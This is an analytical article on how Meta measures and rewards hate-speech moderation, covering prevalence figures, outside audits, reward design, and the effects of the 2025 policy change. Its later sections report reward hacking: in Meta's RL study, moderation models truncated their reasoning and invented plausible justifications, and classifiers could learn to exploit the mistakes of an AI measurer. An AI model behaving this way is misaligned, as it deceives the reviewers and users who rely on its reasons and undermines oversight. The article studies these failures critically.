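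Personalized ranking, one of the changes Facebook credited for the decline, could lower prevalence by hiding hateful posts from people who dislike them while still showing them to people who engage with them. The remaining views would then be more concentrated, but Facebook's figures can't show whether this happened.

Prevalence also depends on the company's rules and labels. Views of a type of post start to count as violations when Facebook bans it and stop counting when Facebook lifts the ban, even if users see the same posts.

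Labelling errors matter more as prevalence falls. If reviewers wrongly label one in 10,000 views of permitted content as hate speech, they add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, a third of the 0.03% that Facebook reported for the third quarter of 2021. Having two reviewers label every item catches careless mistakes, but it does not help when neither recognizes a new slur.

### What outside reviewers checked

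Facebook has twice paid outsiders to examine its figures. The first were the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics whom Facebook asked in 2018 to assess its enforcement reports. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), they received a fixed fee before they began, so that payment would not depend on their conclusions.

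In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb wrote for Facebook that the group found prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate to be reasonable measures in line with best practice. The group also considered Facebook's process for checking its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described". Facebook first published a prevalence figure for hate speech the following year, so the group's endorsement covers the method but not the 0.10% figure.

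The group also made 15 recommendations. It asked for figures on enforcement accuracy, how often users disagreed with decisions, and prevalence by region. It compared prevalence to crime statistics and noted that law enforcement also tries to estimate how many crimes it never learns about. A similar estimate of the hate speech Facebook misses, combined with the number of removals, would give the removal rate. Facebook added figures for appeals and restored posts but said a few recommendations were not feasible.

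The second review was an audit by the accounting firm EY. Facebook promised an audit in August 2020 and chose EY in May 2021, according to Sarang's *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (2020). EY reported in May 2022 that the figures for the fourth quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", and that the company's controls over producing them were suitably designed. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff, with access to dozens of employees.

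On the 2022 press call, Rosen said the advisory group had tested whether Facebook was asking the right questions and EY had tested whether its answers were correct, because "no company should be grading their own homework". EY's opinion is narrower, expressly excluding Meta's policies and the way Meta identifies, labels and acts on violating content. EY therefore checked that Meta had calculated prevalence correctly from its reviewers' labels, but not that the labels were right. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results. Its opinion on the figures is limited to a single quarter, more than a year after RIO's launch, so it does not cover the 94.7% figure or the 0.10–0.11% baseline from which Facebook measured the later decline.

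## How to choose the reward, and how it goes wrong

Anyone who trains a classifier on enforcement results has to choose a reward, the number that training should increase. Facebook has never published RIO's reward, so the evidence on how this choice can go wrong comes from the company's other systems, its leaked research and a 2025 change in its moderation policy.

### What counts as harm

In the earlier example of 100 hateful posts, classifier A catches 90 posts with 100 views each, and classifier B catches 10 posts with 10,000 views each, so B prevents far more hateful views. But suppose the 90 posts are threats against particular people, the other 10 are crude generalizations, and the company counts each view of a threat as 20 times as harmful. A then prevents 180,000 weighted views and B prevents 100,000. A scores higher than B whenever the weight is above about 11.

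The "integrity value" that Meta uses for its review queue includes a weight of this kind. It adds a constant to predicted views and multiplies the sum by severity. If the constant were 100, A would overtake B at a severity weight of about 5.6.

Someone has to set the severity weights, and Facebook had evidence by 2019 that its enforcement did not match what users found most harmful. That year, Facebook researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform, according to a Washington Post investigation carried in the Press Herald. The project became known as "worst of the worst". Of the ten examples users rated most harmful, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and the other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives whom the team visited in southern states gave similar answers.

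According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to automated takedown at Facebook consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, though the period this covers is unclear. The researchers found several causes. Facebook's rules did not distinguish between the groups under attack. The company did not let its software delete many slurs automatically, because the software could not reliably tell abuse from friendly use within a group. The classifiers also mostly found common, milder statements such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, more harmful ones.

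This study predates RIO, so the fault it shows is in the target, not in RIO. If the reward counted every violation equally, training on live results would not have fixed the fault and could have made it worse, because the easiest way to raise such a reward is to catch violations that are common and easy to recognize. Nathan Lambert asked in his Interconnects post how the difficulty of detecting hate speech relates to the harm it does, and saw no guarantee that the most harmful speech is the easiest to block.

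In December 2019 the researchers proposed that Facebook automatically delete hate speech only if it attacked Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else. The team hoped to add more groups after retraining the software. Executives including Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, rejected most of the plan in February 2020. People familiar with the decision told the Post that the executives thought the plan protected too few groups, and a document prepared for Kaplan warned of resistance from "conservative partners".

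Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the full plan would have reduced automated removals of, for example, claims that women are inferior and expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The second example is puzzling, since mixed-race people were one of the five groups in the Post's account. Facebook adopted part of the plan and stopped automatically deleting attacks on white people, men and Americans.

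Stone's objection is a good argument against a rule that turns automatic deletion on or off for whole groups. It is weaker against severity weights, because a classifier would still be rewarded for catching contempt for women, though less than for catching the attacks users rated worst. Facebook would still have had to decide that some attacks are worse than others, and ratings of 75 examples are a weak basis for weights that apply to billions of users.

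### Which costs count

A system rewarded only for preventing harm will tend to delete too much. PRO, Meta's system for choosing how to respond to suspected scrapers, therefore sets a limit on each kind of unwanted effect. But it can only limit effects that someone has thought to measure, and Wilson and colleagues describe two that PRO's engineers added later.

PRO can ask an account's owner to enter a code sent by text, and Meta pays for the messages. Adding this cost to the reward cut spending on texts by 80% without increasing abuse. Suppose a puzzle stops 40 spam posts and a text code stops 41. A system that treats texts as free will always send the text. If the reward counts the cost of a text, and that cost is more than stopping one more spam post is worth, the system switches to the puzzle and still stops almost as much spam.

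In the other case, engineers saw signs that PRO was acting against too many ordinary users on the mobile website, so they added another measure of user experience. The number of users leaving then fell by 68%. This failure is more worrying because it is harder to notice. A company receives a bill for its text messages, but people who give up on a website usually don't explain why, and whatever penalties were already in PRO's reward had not prevented the problem.

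The downsides of a hate-speech system include the reviewers' time it takes, appeals, people who stop posting after a wrongful removal, and wrongful account bans. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta had promised in March, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that people would make the final decision on such appeals. A wrongly banned user can lose years of posts and contacts, but Meta calculates precision from samples of content, so the figure may reveal little about wrongful bans.

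*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for harms that nobody listed in the reward. Its system receives a penalty whenever its response is out of proportion to the violation. Each response suits a range of severities, and the penalty is the squared distance from that range. If a ban suits severities from 0.8 to 1, the penalty for banning someone is 0.09 over a post rated 0.5 and 0.36 over a post rated 0.2. The system also aims for set levels of harmful content and user activity, instead of pushing harm as low as possible. In simulations, it used severe measures more selectively than the alternatives and recovered better from a surge of harmful content. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, but with this penalty engineers don't need to foresee each way an excessive response could hurt people.

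### Who supplies the labels

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in spring 2023. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, so people label only a tiny fraction, mostly posts that software or users have already flagged. If a classifier gives low scores to posts with a new slur, the next classifier has few labelled examples to learn from and may miss them too. Posts that nobody reviewed also can't lower a reward based on reviewers' decisions.

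Platforms usually send reviewers the posts that score between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng add a second, high-priority queue for posts whose labels would teach the system most. When a post arrives, their algorithm estimates how much harm its uncertainty about that type of post could cause. If the estimate is high enough, the post joins the priority queue, which holds only one post at a time so that it doesn't crowd out other reviews. Meta's review-queue algorithm also explores uncertain posts, but Lykouris and Weng argue that methods like it undervalue labels, because they count the benefit of reviewing the current post but not how its label helps with later ones. Their proofs and simulations support their method but assume that reviewers always judge correctly, which is doubtful for hate speech.

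Lambert worried in his Interconnects post that reinforcement learning "may just change the definition of hate speech". He did not explain how, but biased labels could cause this. If the reward rises whenever reviewers confirm a flag, the optimizer will favour classifiers that flag what reviewers readily confirm, such as well-known slurs, over ones that flag sarcasm that reviewers argue about. Sarcastic posts will then appear less often in the review queue, and later in the training data. In practice, "hate speech" will come to mean what the system is good at catching, even though the written policy stays the same.

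The random sample of views that Facebook labels to estimate prevalence is the best protection against this. If the classifier missed sarcastic posts, they would stay up, appear in the sample and keep prevalence high. Lambert's objection is therefore much weaker against a reward based on prevalence than against one based on the review queue. Schroepfer said that RIO's score included prevalence metrics. The sample can still miss rare content. A new slur that accounts for one in 10 million views would probably not appear among 1.6 million labelled views.

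Even with correct labels, a reward that checks only the final answer can have unintended effects. In Meta's December 2025 study, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, researchers first rewarded models for reaching the same verdict as the label. The models were supposed to reason through the policy before giving a verdict, but during training their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

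The models' factual error rate appeared to fall at the same time, largely because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that can be wrong. Models that had first trained on worked examples kept their orderly format but tended to invent plausible reasons for the correct verdict. A platform that uses only the verdict might not mind, but a reviewer or a user who appeals needs the real reason. The researchers therefore also rewarded good reasoning, which they graded against criteria drawn from the policy, and suitable format and length. They report that this made the models more accurate and better at following their instructions. However, other models do some of the grading, so a model could learn to write what those graders score highly.

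### How misses weigh against mistakes

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a miss. In the invented example of 100,000 posts, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 25 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 195 more permitted ones. If the system deletes everything it flags, this is worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion is less than about 13% as bad as a missed hateful post. A company that raises its estimate of that ratio from 10% to 20% should return to the 0.9 threshold. The same classifier would then delete fewer posts with higher precision, but miss more hate speech.

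Meta moved in this direction in January 2025 under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026), Meta scaled back proactive enforcement against hateful conduct (its newer term for hate speech), bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement. It would rely more on user reports instead. Meta also lifted some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender.

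Social Media Today noted less enforcement in several areas, including hateful content, in the second quarter of 2025. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals of harmful content dropped from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it, while public reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Users were already reporting millions of items a week in 2020, so the figures for public reports probably count only removals that followed a report. If so, the increase in those removals offset only 0.5 million of the 17.8 million drop in automatic ones.

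Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also announced that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But a company that removes half as much will make half as many mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same. A 75% drop would suggest better accuracy if removals in the United States fell by only half, but Meta's reports don't establish whether they did. Meta also hadn't published its precision before the change, so there is no baseline.

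Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta reported that they were about 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026. These figures combine different kinds of violation, so precision could be considerably lower for hate speech, which often depends on context.

Meta also said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. That percentage is small mainly because people produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items a quarter, most of which are never at risk of removal. The news aggregator Particle News reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. According to Meta, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the next quarter.

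Precision does not measure how much more hate speech got through. Meta cites prevalence for that, and a spokesman said the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Meta's report for the first half of 2026 lists only nudity and graphic violence as exceptions to stable prevalence. However, prevalence no longer counts views of posts that Meta banned in 2024 and permitted in 2025.

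The spokesman was responding to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an American campaign group that is also asking supporters to sign a letter urging Mark Zuckerberg to restore the earlier protections. For the study, published on 9 June 2026, CCDH analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, over the six months before and after the change. The table gives the counts that Security Management and Ynetnews report, with rates calculated from them.

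| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 → 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 31 → 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 → 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 → 139 |

The headline finding was that abuse tripled and threats quadrupled, but much of the increase came from a larger number of comments. Meta had also begun recommending more political content, which gave politicians a bigger audience. As a share of comments, bullying and harassment did not change, while threats and hate rose by about 70%. A politician who gets four times as many threats is worse off regardless, but the shares are a better guide to the effect of weaker moderation.

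CCDH used two of OpenAI's language models to classify the comments, and manual checks found them about 79% accurate. That figure probably describes the flagged comments. It can't be the accuracy across all comments, because a 21% error rate would mean about 1.6 million errors, and the models flagged only about 102,000 comments. If a fifth of the flagged comments were false alarms in both periods, the counts are too high but the growth rates are right.

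The larger weakness is that the study has no comparison group. The political climate also changed in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and people may have become angrier. Similar data from a platform that did not change its moderation would help separate the two causes. Meta's figures don't refute the study either, because comments to 100 politicians make up such a small share of all views that hate among them could rise by 70% without visibly affecting prevalence.

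### When AI also measures the result

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. An A/B test of prevalence can need millions of labelled views, so cheap AI labels would make such tests, and rewards based on them, far more practical.

*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes a system that samples content, giving some items a higher chance of selection, and has a language model label it using instructions that experts have checked. To correct for the uneven sampling, a post that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) also combines machine-assisted sampling with labels from a language model. Labelling separately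 for every experiment is still too expensive on a large platform, so the first paper proposes a cheaper stand-in for the model's labels. A reward based on that stand-in is two steps removed from a person's judgement.

Weighting corrects for an uneven sample but not for wrong labels, and AI labels may be wrong about the same content as AI enforcement. Suppose a million views include 1,000 of hate speech, and the enforcement model prevents 600 of them. True prevalence is then about 0.04%. If the measuring model misses similar content and detects only 100 of the remaining 400 views, measured prevalence is 0.01%. Training the enforcement model to reduce that number would train it to catch those 100 but not the other 300. Measured prevalence could fall to zero while users still saw hate speech, and the random sample would no longer protect against the drift that Lambert feared.

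Meta has not said whether it uses separate models for enforcement and measurement, which makes its nudity figures harder to interpret. It reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. If language models also helped to measure prevalence in that period, part of the fall could reflect a change in labelling.

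Changes in labelling have changed Meta's figures before, even when people did the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in graphic violence on Facebook to better training for labellers. In late 2025, changes to reviewer training and review procedures raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half.

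A company can guard against these problems by having people label a random part of each sample and keeping those labels out of training. When it switches to AI measurement, it can also run both methods for a few quarters and publish both results. If the AI estimate fell while the human one stayed level, the company would know that its classifiers had learned to exploit the measuring model's mistakes.
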